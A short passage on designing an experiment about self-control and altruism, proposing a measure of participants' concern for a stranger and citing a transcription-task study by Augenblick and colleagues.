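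The experimenter would also need to measure how much each participant cares about the stranger, for example by asking how long she would work to spare him an hour on the same day. If participants who care little about him turned down both wrongs when they decided early, self-control would seem to bring some concern for others. If they turned down the quick wrong but accepted the slow one, self-control would seem to help them pursue whatever ends they already had. The experiment would need many participants because the effect may be small. The students who transcribed Greek letters for Augenblick and colleagues cut their work by only about 9% when it was due that day.
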